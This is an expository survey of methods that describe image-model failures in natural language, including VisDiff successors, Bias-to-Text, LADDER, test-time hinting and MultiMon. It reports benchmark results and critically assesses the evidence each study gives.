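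VisDiff describes how two generators differ overall but not which prompts produce the difference. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) introduces CompCon, a method for finding those prompts. A vision-language model looks for differences between the two generators' images for the same prompt. A language model then describes the prompts that produce a difference, writes new ones that fit the description, and revises the description after seeing which of them also produce it. Using CompCon, the researchers found that PixArt, an image generator, adds flames to scenes of strong emotion. On 60 planted differences, CompCon's first answer scored 0.60 and VisDiff's scored 0.47. The researchers attribute the gap to captions that leave out fine detail.

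### X-rays

VisDiff depends on models trained mostly on everyday pictures from the web. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets whose differences radiologists had approved, and VisDiff's first answer scored 2%.

They then replaced VisDiff's parts one at a time. With the original models, the right description was somewhere in the candidate list 29% of the time. A captioning model trained on X-rays raised this to 78%, but the first answer still scored only 10% because CLIP could not pick out the right candidate. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on X-rays raised the first answer's score to 29% and left the 78% unchanged, so both halves of VisDiff had contributed to the failure. The largest later gain, from 33% to 44%, came from giving the proposer its five best candidates and having it try again. The finished system reached 47%.

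Shen and colleagues also used it to audit a classifier that predicts a patient's race from an X-ray. Among images the classifier was confident about, the differences between White and Asian patients mostly concerned the position of tubes and ports and how normal the lungs looked. These differences suggest what the classifier might use, but one would have to edit the tubes and ports out of the images to learn whether it relies on them.

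### Driving images

A photograph from a car's camera may show a dozen vehicles, several pedestrians and a building site, and a one-sentence caption has to leave most of this out. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, argue that comparing whole scenes like this will rarely produce useful descriptions. Their system instead compares objects of the same kind, such as pedestrians with pedestrians. It crops each object from the image, along with some of its surroundings, and draws a red box around the object.

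They kept VisDiff's two steps but replaced its models with newer open ones. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, proposes descriptions either from captions or directly from 40 separate images, without a grid. SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, ranks the descriptions. They also tried removing the verifier by giving Qwen3-VL 100 images from each set and asking it for a ranked list of descriptions.

Their benchmark has 180 pairs of image sets from web searches and 140 from real driving data. For 60 of the driving pairs, human annotations determined which images went into each set. For the other 80, CLIP chose the images that best fitted a keyword. The table cells again give accuracy for the first answer and for the top five, in percent.

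| Method | Web images | Driving, chosen by annotation | Driving, chosen by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, then SigLIP 2 | 73 / 88 | 56 / 78 | 64 / 80 |
| Captions, then SigLIP 2 | 70 / 83 | 60 / 83 | 63 / 81 |
| Subtracted vectors, then SigLIP 2 | 33 / 45 | 20 / 28 | 41 / 55 |
| Images, no verifier | 64 / 85 | 53 / 70 | 49 / 62 |

Captions no longer have an advantage, which Truetsch and colleagues attribute to models now accepting many images at full size. Driving images are harder than web images, partly because the cut-outs are often small, dark or blurred. Some of the annotated differences are also hard for people to see, such as the difference between a parked car and a stopped car with its driver inside. The last column may overstate the system's performance, since a model much like the verifier selected the images.

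The researchers did not run the original VisDiff, or the new version on whole frames, so the study doesn't measure how much the cut-outs help. It does show that VisDiff's design has trouble with rare differences, even with stronger models. When the researchers diluted both sets with similar images, accuracy held up until about half of each set was filler and then fell quickly. None of the methods was reliable at very low concentrations of the original images. A self-driving car has to recognise ambulances, which make up only 42 of the 784,444 labelled vehicles in nuImages, one of the driving datasets, or about one in 19,000.

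In another test, the researchers completely shuffled the images between the two sets in each pair, so that no difference remained. Without a verifier, the method still named the original difference 35% of the time, presumably because it detected two kinds of image and attributed them to different sets. With a verifier, this rate fell towards zero, as it should when the sets don't differ.

In a trial without known answers, the system compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. Five of its top eight descriptions concerned construction workers or building sites, which would be useful to a company moving its cars from Boston to Singapore. The researchers found support for all eight in the dataset's labels or in public statistics, but some of it was indirect. For instance, average temperatures suggest that T-shirts are more common in Singapore, but they don't show that the photographs contain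 more of them. Several of the AUCs were about 0.54, so a difference between the sets can be real and useful but barely help to identify which set a single image came from.

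## Finding a classifier's biases in captions of its mistakes: Bias-to-Text

Bias-to-Text (B2T), which Kim and colleagues first posted in 2023, is a keyword system designed specifically to find a classifier's faults, whereas VisDiff can compare any two sets of images. B2T captions the images the classifier got wrong, extracts common words from the captions, and uses CLIP to check which words match the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. It doesn't use a language model to reason about the captions, and it outputs a list of keywords rather than sentences.

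### How B2T works

B2T usually audits one class at a time. For the class "waterbird", it runs the subject model on a validation set with known labels and collects the waterbird images the model misclassified. ClipCap, a captioning model, writes a sentence about each image. YAKE, a keyword extraction algorithm, then picks up to 20 keywords from the captions, each at most three words long.

Many common words have nothing to do with the errors. ClipCap learned from web captions in which general terms replace specific names, which is probably why it often calls a bird a "biological species". It does so whether or not the classifier gets the bird right. B2T therefore scores each keyword a against the images themselves:

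s(a) = sim(a, D_wrong) − sim(a, D_correct)

D_wrong and D_correct are the images the classifier got wrong and right. The term sim(a, D) is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vector for "a photo of a [keyword]" and the vectors of the images in D. A positive score means the keyword is closer to the images the classifier got wrong than to those it got right.

For waterbirds, "forest" scored 2.12. The published scores must be 100 times the raw difference in average similarity, because some exceed 2, the largest possible gap between two cosines. For example, "forest" would score 2.12 if the average similarity to "a photo of a forest" were 0.2312 for the misclassified waterbirds and 0.2100 for the others, a difference of 0.0212. "Biological species" scored −0.11, so B2T rejects it.

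The score depends on both how unevenly an attribute is spread and how strongly CLIP matches the keyword to it. Suppose images with the attribute have an average similarity of m₁ to the keyword and images without it m₀, whether or not the classifier got them right. The score is then V × (m₁ − m₀), where V is the validity of the keyword as a description of the errors. A word that CLIP matches strongly will outscore one with the same validity that it matches weakly, so scores for different keywords are only roughly comparable.

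A second measure, easier to interpret, is subgroup accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on images whose captions contain the keyword. Both measures take little compute. On one consumer graphics card, captioning 19,867 images took about half an hour, and extracting and scoring the keywords took less than a minute.

### Known shortcuts

An earlier version of the paper, *Bias-to-Text* by Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), gives detailed results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to decide whether a person is blond, and most of the blond people are women. The classifier recognised 86.0% of blond people overall. The table shows six of the 20 keywords for the blond people it missed.

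| Keyword | Score | Subgroup accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| artist | 0.16 | 69.6% |
| comedy | 0.16 | 88.2% |
| hair | 0.02 | 91.2% |
| actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |

B2T found the known shortcut, since "man" has by far the highest score and very low accuracy. But the score is a poor guide to how severe a bias is. The classifier did even worse on images captioned "player" (a sports player), though that keyword's score is only a third as high. "Artist" and "comedy" have the same score, but accuracy is well below average for "artist" and slightly above average for "comedy".

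Kim and colleagues write that keywords with high scores tend to have low subgroup accuracy. Across all 20 keywords for blond people, the correlation between score and accuracy is about −0.5, and it disappears without "man" and "player". They also present "hair" as a new bias that reflects unusual hairstyles. But the classifier was right on 91.2% of the images with "hair" in the caption, which is better than its average for the class, so these images are not an error slice.

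On Waterbirds, the highest-scoring keywords for misclassified waterbirds were "forest" (2.12), "woods" (1.94), "tree" (1.45) and "branch" (1.20). For misclassified landbirds, they were "ocean" (3.41), "beach" (2.83), "surfer" (2.73) and "boat" (2.16). The next keyword for waterbirds, "prey", scored only 0.20, far below the background words.

To test whether these words identify the right images, Kim and colleagues had CLIP use them to find images from the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land. They measured the result with F1, which combines the share of selected images that belong to the group with the share of the group that CLIP found, and equals 1 for a perfect selection. CLIP scored 0.35 with the plain group names "land" and "water" and 0.76 with B2T's keywords, so the more specific words were evidently more useful to it. However, someone first had to sort the keywords into land and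 water words, and the list used in the test leaves out "rocks", "sunset" and "kite", which all had positive scores for landbirds. In CelebA, where the keyword "man" is practically the group's name, both methods scored 0.96.

Kim and colleagues also report higher AUCs for B2T than for Domino and another earlier method when identifying the rare groups in both datasets. El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025) independently reproduced the work in *Revisiting B2T*. They confirmed that B2T outperforms other methods at finding biases, and that it can extract bias keywords from captions and tell whether a word represents a bias. They rejected the claim that B2T can find labelling errors in a dataset, because it did not find relevant ones.

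The score compares the contents of the wrong and right images, regardless of how many are wrong, so a high score does not mean that the fault is common. If a classifier misses only three waterbirds and all three are in forests, "forest" will still score highly. Kim and colleagues compared the ordinary Waterbirds classifier with one trained to do well on its worst group. The score for "ocean" fell from 3.41 to 1.98, but "forest" fell only from 2.12 to 1.83, and "tree" rose from 1.45 to 1.66.

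### Data without a known answer

Kim and colleagues also applied B2T to all classes at once in a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and images from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, tattoos and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. An ImageNet classifier was 52.8% accurate overall, but its accuracy was about 20% on images with "hand drawn illustration" in the caption (score 2.02), 30% for "drawing" (1.61) and 10% for "tattoo" (1.27). For CLIP, which was 74.4% accurate, no keyword scored above 0.64. These results are convincing, but the researchers had added the artistic images themselves and knew that classifiers struggle with them.

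Ordinary ImageNet photographs are a better test of whether B2T can discover biases. Kim and colleagues chose the classes on which a ResNet-50 did worst. For images of "toilet tissue" that the classifier had labelled "paper towel", B2T returned the keyword "cat". They suggest that the classifier associates cats with kitchens, where paper towels are more likely. That is possible, but a cat playing with a roll may also unwind it or hide part of it. Removing the cat from the pictures would help to separate these explanations.

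ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, which makes such findings unreliable. Suppose a classifier gets half of them wrong and a word appears in five captions. Even if the word has nothing to do with the mistakes, all five images will be misclassified about one time in 40. Since 50 captions contain dozens of different words, a few may well appear to predict failure perfectly. B2T, like VisDiff, has no validation split for detecting these coincidences.

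Other keywords need interpretation, because an engineer who took them literally could collect the wrong pictures. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels. For wardrobes in this collection that an ImageNet classifier missed, B2T returned "cave". Kim and colleagues explain that wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark spaces that resemble caves.

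In a set of faces labelled male or female, the keyword for misclassified males was "girl", which the researchers read as a sign of age bias. If the labels are right, the captioning model made the same mistake as the classifier, and the keyword describes the images incorrectly. It is still a useful clue because it leads an engineer to look at pictures of boys.

### Changing the captioning model

Kim and colleagues repeated the CelebA and Waterbirds audits with four other captioning models (BLIP, OFA, CoCa and BLIP-2), then checked which of nine keywords each of the five models produced.

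| Keyword | Class | Found by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest | waterbird | 5 of 5 | |
| beach | landbird | 5 of 5 | |
| man | blond | 4 of 5 | OFA |
| bamboo | waterbird | 4 of 5 | ClipCap |
| ocean | landbird | 4 of 5 | BLIP |
| boat | landbird | 4 of 5 | BLIP |
| woods | waterbird | 3 of 5 | OFA, CoCa |
| trees | waterbird | 2 of 5 | ClipCap, BLIP, OFA |
| surfer | landbird | 1 of 5 | all except ClipCap |

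Only the keywords "forest" and "beach" appeared with every captioning model. The paper says that the models agree on the most severe biases, which is true of Waterbirds if one reads the keywords as a group. Every model produced at least one land word for waterbirds and one water word for landbirds, so an engineer could have found the background problem with any of them. The claim is less true of CelebA, where the most important keyword, "man", never appeared with OFA.

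The table also slightly understates the agreement, because it lists "trees" as missing for ClipCap even though "tree" was one of ClipCap's top keywords for waterbirds.

"Surfer" is harder to judge. ClipCap may have described surfers that the other models left out, or it may have added them to captions of empty beaches. The high CLIP score doesn't show which happened, because a picture of a beach is probably close to "surfer" in CLIP's vector space whether or not anyone is surfing. Kim and colleagues suggest combining several captioning models, which should recover missing keywords and would show which keywords depend on a single model.

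The scoring step is fairly stable. Across four phrasings of the CLIP text, from the bare keyword to "a photo of a bird in [keyword]", "forest" and "woods" scored between 1.70 and 2.28, while "wild" and "prey" never exceeded 0.45. *SPELUNKA* (2026), a newer method that also extracts words from captions, tested the effect of changing models more broadly. On pictures of jewellery and of happy people, its results mostly pointed in the same direction with three captioning models (BLIP, LLaVA and Qwen) and three image-text models (CLIP, AIMv2 and SigLIP). This is encouraging for caption-based methods in general, but agreement on direction is a looser test than finding the same keyword.

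### What a keyword leaves out

A keyword such as "man" is easy to check, because an engineer can collect images of blond men, run the classifier on them and count the mistakes without having to interpret a long description. But the keyword doesn't explain how the attribute relates to the failure. The classifier could be relying on the face instead of the hair, or the blond men in the collection could have shorter or darker hair than the women. Subgroup accuracy would be low in both cases.

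*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) tries to bring the keywords closer to what the classifier uses. It uses Grad-CAM to estimate, from the classifier's internal gradients, which parts of an image contributed most to its answer, then hides the rest before captioning the image. The paper reports that this masking improved B2T's results. On CelebA images that go against the usual pattern, such as blond men, the highlighted regions overlapped more with the face than with the hair, which supports the first explanation of "man". This evidence is indirect, because Grad-CAM only estimates which regions mattered, and nobody has changed those regions to see whether the classifier's answer changes.

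*UNMASK* (2026) audits text classifiers. A language model proposes properties of the text that the classifier may use as shortcuts, and for each one writes a small true-or-false program that checks whether a text has the property without further judgement. Another language model then edits texts to test whether the property affects the classifier's answer. B2T's keywords can't be checked as exactly, because a caption may omit "forest" even when the picture shows one.

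Captions omit many details. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) measured how well BLIP-2 captions recover attributes that people had labelled. The average F1 was 0.66 for actions and 0.64 for objects, but only 0.37 for Waterbirds backgrounds and 0.27 for facial attributes in CelebA. B2T can still work because a word only needs to appear in a fair number of captions, and backgrounds like forests are mentioned often enough. If a classifier fails on blurred pictures or unusual camera angles, B2T might never produce a keyword for the problem, since people seldom mention such things in captions. Captions of specialised images can be useless. Kim and colleagues found that ClipCap described chest X-rays with phrases such as "broken nose".

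B2T also needs mistakes to caption, and *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) points out that B2T can therefore find a shortcut only if the validation set contains images that go against it. If every waterbird in the validation set were on water, a classifier that relied on the background would get them right, and there would be no forest pictures among its errors. The method in that paper looks for shortcuts in the classifier's weights instead. Choi and Lim look for them in the training data, using sparse autoencoder features to measure which backgrounds and objects are unusually common in each class. Their approach can detect that most waterbirds are on water before anyone trains a classifier, but it can't show whether a particular classifier has learned to depend on the water.

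## Using failure descriptions to correct a model: LADDER and later methods

An engineer who learns that a classifier fails on waterbirds over land can collect more pictures of them. LADDER automates a remedy that needs no new pictures. It uses each failure description to sort existing images into groups, then retrains part of the classifier on a balanced mix of those groups. A drop in errors after retraining is evidence that the description was right only if a wrong description would have helped less.

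### How LADDER works

LADDER first requires a set of sentences describing images. For photographs, the captioning model BLIP generates captions for the validation images. For chest X-rays, Ghosh and colleagues used radiologists' reports from a different collection of X-rays.

The next step finds sentences that separate the classifier's successes from its failures. The classifier converts each image x into a vector Φ(x), from which its final layer computes the answer. LADDER fits a linear map π that translates these vectors into CLIP's vector space, or into that of a medical version of CLIP. For each class, it then computes a difference of averages:

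Δ = E[π(Φ(x)) | x classified correctly] − E[π(Φ(x)) | x misclassified]

LADDER retrieves the sentences whose vectors are most similar to Δ, 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images. For waterbirds, these sentences mention docks, boats and the ocean, which the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. Subtracting vectors worked badly in the VisDiff tests, but there a model had to turn the difference directly into words, whereas LADDER only uses it to select existing sentences.

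GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and suggests attributes that the classifier may depend on. The prompt gives the task ("bird species") but not the dataset's name or its known bias. GPT-4o also writes five test sentences for each hypothesis H. LADDER averages their vectors into one vector t and scores every image:

s(x) = π(Φ(x)) · t

Images that score below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. They form an error slice if the classifier's error rate on them exceeds the class average by LADDER's 10% margin.

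To correct the classifier, LADDER converts each score into a probability and labels an image as having the attribute if the probability exceeds 0.5. For each hypothesis, it uses these labels to build a balanced set of held-out validation images and retrains only the classifier's final layer on that set, producing one final layer per hypothesis. For a new image, LADDER uses the layer whose hypothesis gives the highest score.

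### A problem with the scores

The score comes from the same vector the classifier uses for its answer, so low-scoring images may be misclassified more often even if the attribute is irrelevant. In MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, all the published test sentences for the dog class mention a dog, as in "A dog running on the beach near the ocean." When the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, its vector for that image probably resembles the vector for a cat image. The image would then score low against any sentence about dogs, so almost any hypothesis could appear to identify errors.

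The X-ray results fit this concern. When LADDER's scores determine which patients have a chest tube, the classifier detects a collapsed lung in about 98% of patients with a tube and 31% of those without. When annotations determine which patients have no tube, the rate for that group is 60.3%. The 31% and 60.3% figures may come from different sets of images, but a gap this large could also arise because low scores partly select for the classifier's errors.

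Kim and colleagues found that CLIP mistook ants near flowers for bees, horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings, and stethoscopes with babies for baby pacifiers. LADDER reports higher accuracy on these three ImageNet classes when nearly the same attributes are present. Accuracy was 69.8% for ants with a yellow flower and 62.4% without, 82.7% for horizontal bars with a playground and 61.4% without, and 93.6% for stethoscopes with children and 58.2% without. Both findings could be true, since LADDER was probably auditing a different classifier, but checking this would require independent labels for flowers, playgrounds and children. LADDER's table for horizontal bars also lists "black ant" as a bias, with almost the same figures as the table for ants, which looks like a copying error.

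Ghosh and colleagues avoided the problem by giving GPT-4o patient records instead of sentences. GPT-4o suggested that a breast cancer classifier depended on the patient's age and the image format, and the researchers tested both ideas with the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10% between two image formats.

### Accuracy before and after

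The correction tests used Waterbirds, CelebA, the NIH chest X-rays and two sets of mammograms, RSNA and VinDr. In the X-rays, the worst group is patients with a collapsed lung and no chest tube. In the mammograms, it is patients with cancer or a suspicious finding but no calcifications (small mineral deposits). Calcifications can be a real sign of cancer, so the model's error is relying on them too heavily.

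The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent. GroupDRO gives groups with high error rates more weight in training, and DFR retrains the final layer on a balanced validation set. Class reweighting gives the rarer class more weight but doesn't account for attributes such as background.

| Method | Uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
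| Ordinary training | No | 69.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 69.8 | 45.6 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 | 87.3 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 87.1 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 67.1 |
| DFR | Yes | 88.2 | 87.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| LADDER | No | 91.4 | 88.9 | 76.2 | 76.4 | 82.5 |

LADDER has the best result on every dataset without using any group labels. Its lead is under a point on CelebA and more than 14 points on VinDr. The loss in average accuracy was small except on CelebA, where accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.8%. The paper reports a spread of exactly zero across three runs for every LADDER result on medical images, so it is hard to judge how much those results would vary.

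LADDER can also correct two faults at once. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object can mislead the classifier. When both were misleading, accuracy dropped by 69.2 points for the ordinary classifier and 3.8 points for the corrected one. However, the correction lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 92.2%.

The choice of language model made little difference on Waterbirds and CelebA, where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B led to nearly identical worst-group accuracy, but GPT-4o and Gemini did better on medical images. Replacing BLIP's captions with GPT-4o's raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 90.3% on CelebA. The paper's appendix lists 94.5% and 91.9% for the GPT-4o captions, without an explanation for the difference. ClipCap's captions also rank last on both datasets in the appendix, but they beat BLIP's on Waterbirds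 in the main table.

LADDER can work without captions if a vision-language model describes the correctly classified images. For photographs, this worked about as well as using existing captions. For X-rays, real radiology reports gave better results than generated ones.

### Keywords as group labels and prompts

Kim and colleagues also used Bias-to-Text's keywords to correct models. They used CLIP to compare each training image with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and assign it to a land or water group. They trained a classifier with GroupDRO on these inferred groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.4% on CelebA. Training with the true groups gave 89.9% and 90.0%, so the keywords worked as well as human labels.

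They also tried correcting CLIP without training. CLIP normally classifies a bird by comparing its image with phrases such as "a photo of a landbird". The researchers added the same background words to the phrases for both classes and averaged the results, so that the background would matter less. The table shows worst-group accuracy with different sets of words.

| Words added | CelebA | Waterbirds |
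|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 50.3% |
| Group names, such as "land" and "water" | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Keywords with negative scores | 72.9% | 45.4% |
| Keywords with positive scores | 80.0% | 61.7% |

As a control, adding keywords that Bias-to-Text had rejected made CLIP worse, so the gain doesn't come from simply adding words. But the rejected keywords include uninformative ones such as "bird". Plausible but irrelevant backgrounds, such as "desert" or "kitchen", would have been a harder test.

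The group names "land" and "water" describe the Waterbirds fault correctly, but adding them gained only 3.4 points. When a correction fails, the description may be right but too general for the method that uses it.

### Does a successful correction confirm the description?

Ghosh and colleagues applied LADDER's retraining to groups found by Domino and by Facts, another algorithm that clusters errors. LADDER's own groups led to higher worst-group accuracy, so the choice of groups matters. But Domino and Facts are also designed to find real faults, and Ghosh and colleagues did not run LADDER with random or deliberately wrong hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't show what arbitrary groups would achieve.

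Class reweighting, which uses no failure descriptions, gained 17.0 points on Waterbirds, compared with LADDER's 22.3, and 25.1 points on CelebA, compared with LADDER's 26.7. Waterbirds and blond people are the rarer classes in these datasets, so giving them more weight also helps the rare groups within them. LADDER's gains on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence that its descriptions help. The medical results are more favourable to LADDER, since reweighting gained less than half as much as LADDER on VinDr and a fifth as much on NIH, and made results on RSNA worse.

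The retraining data may also help. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is evenly split between land and water backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label. Retraining the final layer on those images might fix much of the fault without any grouping. A fair control would shuffle the inferred labels among the images and keep everything else in LADDER the same.

LADDER also outperformed DFR on Waterbirds, even though DFR used the true groups, so more accurate groups can't explain LADDER's lead. The lead may come from using several final layers or from correcting other faults.

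Kim and colleagues tested a meaningless keyword by adding "face" to "man" for CelebA, where every picture shows a face. Worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.0%. They argue that a meaningless keyword produces random groups, which do no harm. If so, a correction based on several descriptions can succeed even when some of them are useless, so its success doesn't confirm each one. To measure what "man" contributed, they would have had to train with "face" alone.

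### Predicting failures and giving hints

Companies often sell access to a vision-language model without letting customers retrain it. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the subject model unchanged and trains a small model to read each image and question and write a hint, which is added to the subject model's prompt.

They first checked whether failures follow a pattern. GPT-5 sorted the errors of three inexpensive models into 12 categories, such as counting, spatial relations and misread text. When two models failed on the same question, their errors got the same label 71–76% of the time. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since any wrong answer to "how many?" looks like a counting error. A predictor given only the image and question could also identify which questions a model would get wrong, with an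 AUC of about 0.8.

The hint writer never receives these categories. Its training data came from GPT-5, which saw the correct answer to each question and wrote a hint that was not supposed to reveal it. The researchers kept the hints that led the subject model to a correct answer when it tried the question again. They fine-tuned the hint writer, Qwen3-VL-4B, on these hints, then used reinforcement learning to reward hints that corrected wrong answers and penalise those that made correct answers wrong.

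In one example, three people in summer clothes were sitting in a fire engine, and Claude 4.5 Haiku called them firefighters. After receiving the hint to check for uniforms and helmets, it changed its answer to "visitors", which was correct.

The table shows accuracy on 1,145 test questions. For the true failure category, the researchers provided GPT-5's label on questions the model had previously got wrong, and asked the model to think step by step on the others.

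| Added to the prompt | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| True failure category | 76.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| List of all 12 categories | 75.6% | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| Hint from the untrained writer | 79.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Hint from the trained writer | 84.3% | 90.6% | 88.1% |

Telling a model what kind of mistake it was about to make didn't reliably help, even though the label came from a model that had seen the correct answer. When given the error category, Claude corrected 7% of its errors, compared with 26% when the researchers asked it to think step by step. A correct description can therefore be too general to be useful for correction. The trained hints corrected 46–62% of errors and made 3–6% of correct answers wrong.

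The reason the hints work is less clear. In all three published examples, the hint contrasts the model's wrong answer with the right one, as in "Firefighters vs visitors". The questions have four options, so the hint may help by narrowing the choice. Hou and colleagues tested whether hints leak the answer by training small text models to guess it from the options and the hint. They found no significant improvement over using the options alone, but the models may have been too weak to use the information. A successful hint also doesn't confirm a diagnosis of the original error, because the hint contains new advice about the particular image.

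The hints also improved five other models without retraining, but by less than a point on the three strongest, which already answered at least 90% of questions correctly.

### A catalogue of failures for VisionPsy-Nano

*VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari et al., 2026) uses failure descriptions to choose training data for a vision-language model small enough to run on a phone. The auditing model, Qwen3.6-27B, is about 60 times larger than the subject model. In each round, it looks at images from sources on which the subject model has been failing and writes up to four questions about each image. It grades the subject model's answers, then revises a catalogue of weaknesses that guides the next round of questions.

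The researchers started the catalogue with 13 weaknesses they already suspected. Over 300 rounds and 18,148 questions, the auditing model made the descriptions of these weaknesses more specific. For example, it expanded "Misreads prices, times, codes" to include mistakes such as reading "35%" as "39". Within the first 51 rounds, the auditing model also added all 24 of the new weaknesses, including misreading stem-and-leaf plots. The subject model failed or partly failed 78% of the graded questions, but this is not its normal error rate, because the loop is designed to target weak spots.

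Hashmi and colleagues grouped the weaknesses into six areas, trained a specialist copy of the model for each, and merged the copies. Across 17 benchmarks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 62.3. Most of the gain came from earlier, general training, and the specialists added only 1.0 point.

As a control, they also trained copies on random data of the same size. The table compares the best copy of each type with the model before specialist training.

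| Area | Before | Random data | Failure-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and text in images | 70.9 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| Visual perception | 61.7 | 61.8 | 61.9 |
| Reasoning | 51.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Following instructions | 65.3 | 64.5 | 65.2 |

The paper says that failure-guided data outperformed random data in all four areas, but only the gain on documents is substantial. Even that gain may not come entirely from the failure descriptions, because the failure-guided data included examples that the larger model had written and checked, and the paper doesn't say whether the random data did too.

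The evidence is clearer for "doom loops", in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. On 395 prompts that call for long answers, the general and specialist training had increased the number of loops from 4 to 17. The researchers then trained the model to prefer its own clean answers to its looping ones, and the number fell to 1. A program can detect loops directly by looking for repeated phrases and lines, so benchmark scores are not needed to confirm this description. However, the same rules selected the training examples and scored the test, so the count would omit any repetition they miss.

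## Finding failures without labelled mistakes: MultiMon

Bias-to-Text and LADDER both start from a list of a classifier's mistakes, which is easy to compile when every image has a label. An image generator's outputs have no such labels, because many different pictures would be correct for a prompt like "a shelf with a few books". Someone normally has to look at each picture to decide whether it fits the prompt.

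Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, find failures without labelled mistakes using a system called MultiMon. It looks for erroneous agreement, where two inputs produce the same output but should produce different ones. If a generator draws the same picture for "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", at least one picture is wrong, and MultiMon can flag the failure without identifying which one.

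MultiMon can look for failures without generating images. Many generators begin by passing the prompt through CLIP's text encoder, so if CLIP gives two prompts nearly the same vector, the generator has little information to tell them apart. The subject model is therefore CLIP's text encoder, and comparing two vectors takes much less compute than generating two images or videos.

### How MultiMon works

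The first step, scraping, collects suspicious pairs of sentences. Tong and colleagues used sentences from SNLI and captions from MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. MultiMon computes the cosine similarity of every possible pair with both CLIP and DistilRoBERTa, a language model that serves as the reference for meaning. It drops pairs that DistilRoBERTa rates above 0.7, then keeps the 150 with the highest CLIP similarity. It had many to choose from in SNLI, whose 157,351 sentences form about 12 billion pairs, 33,922 of which counted as erroneous agreements.

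The limit of 0.7 is low enough to remove most paraphrases, but it also removes many pairs that differ in meaning. MultiMon tends to miss failures that CLIP and DistilRoBERTa share.

GPT-4, acting as the proposer, then reads the 150 pairs and lists general types of failure. The researchers instructed it to describe each type specifically enough that someone could produce new examples, and to focus on differences that matter visually. They ran this prompt three times for each collection.

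In the last step, GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs to fit each failure description. A pair is successful if its CLIP similarity exceeds 0.88, and the success rate is the share of successful pairs. This tests whether a description predicts failures beyond the pairs used to write it.

### The 14 failures

| Failure | What CLIP confuses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An action and its negation | 100% |
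| Quantifiers | Many apples and few apples | 98.7% |
| Time | Opening a present and being about to open it | 96.2% |
| Roles | A girl pushing a boy and a boy pushing a girl | 91.5% |
| Absence and presence | A landscape with and without a river | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | A cat on top of a car and underneath it | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | Slightly different meanings or connotations | 86.6% |
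| Numbers | Six birds and eleven birds | 72.0% |
| Near synonyms | Words with almost the same meaning | 65.9% |
| Intensity | Stronger and weaker forms of an action | 62.5% |
| Subject identity | A man and a woman, or an adult and a child | 62.2% |
| Actions and states | A moving car and a parked car | 41.5% |
| Attributes | Different colours or sizes | 35.3% |
| Homonyms | Different meanings of the same word | 1.2% |

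Eleven of the 14 have success rates above 50%, although the paper's text gives 12. The homonym description is wrong by MultiMon's own test, since only one of its 82 pairs succeeded, but Tong and colleagues still count it.

A high success rate doesn't always mean a fault either. Near synonyms ought to have similar vectors, and MultiMon uses DistilRoBERTa only for scraping, so nothing checks that the new pairs differ in meaning. People who later examined a sample of the new pairs judged that about 9% described visually identical scenes.

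The choice of auditing model affects how many of the failures are found. Claude v1.3 found 11 and GPT-3.5 found eight. Users can also steer the search towards a particular application. For self-driving cars, GPT-3.5 selected pairs whose difference is important for driving, and GPT-4 described five failures from them. Four of these had success rates above 95%, including a failure to distinguish a car that is turning left from one that will turn left.

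### What GPT-4 named without the evidence

GPT-4 may have learned about CLIP's weaknesses during training, in which case the scraped pairs would be unnecessary. To test this, Tong and colleagues repeated the categorising prompt without them. GPT-4 named only two of the 14 failures, homonyms and subtle differences. New pairs written from these two descriptions had success rates of 4.9% and 53.7%, an average of 29.3%, compared with 71% for the 14 descriptions based on scraped pairs.

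Part of that gap comes from comparing different failures. With the scraped pairs, GPT-4's descriptions of the same two failures scored 1.2% and 86.6%, an average of 44%. The pairs improved its description of subtle differences but not of homonyms, which GPT-4 probably guessed both with and without them.

The control shows that, with this prompt, GPT-4 needed the pairs to name the other 12 failures. This is better evidence of discovery than the Apple benchmark of detector errors provides, because on that benchmark descriptions written from the task alone beat those based on images.

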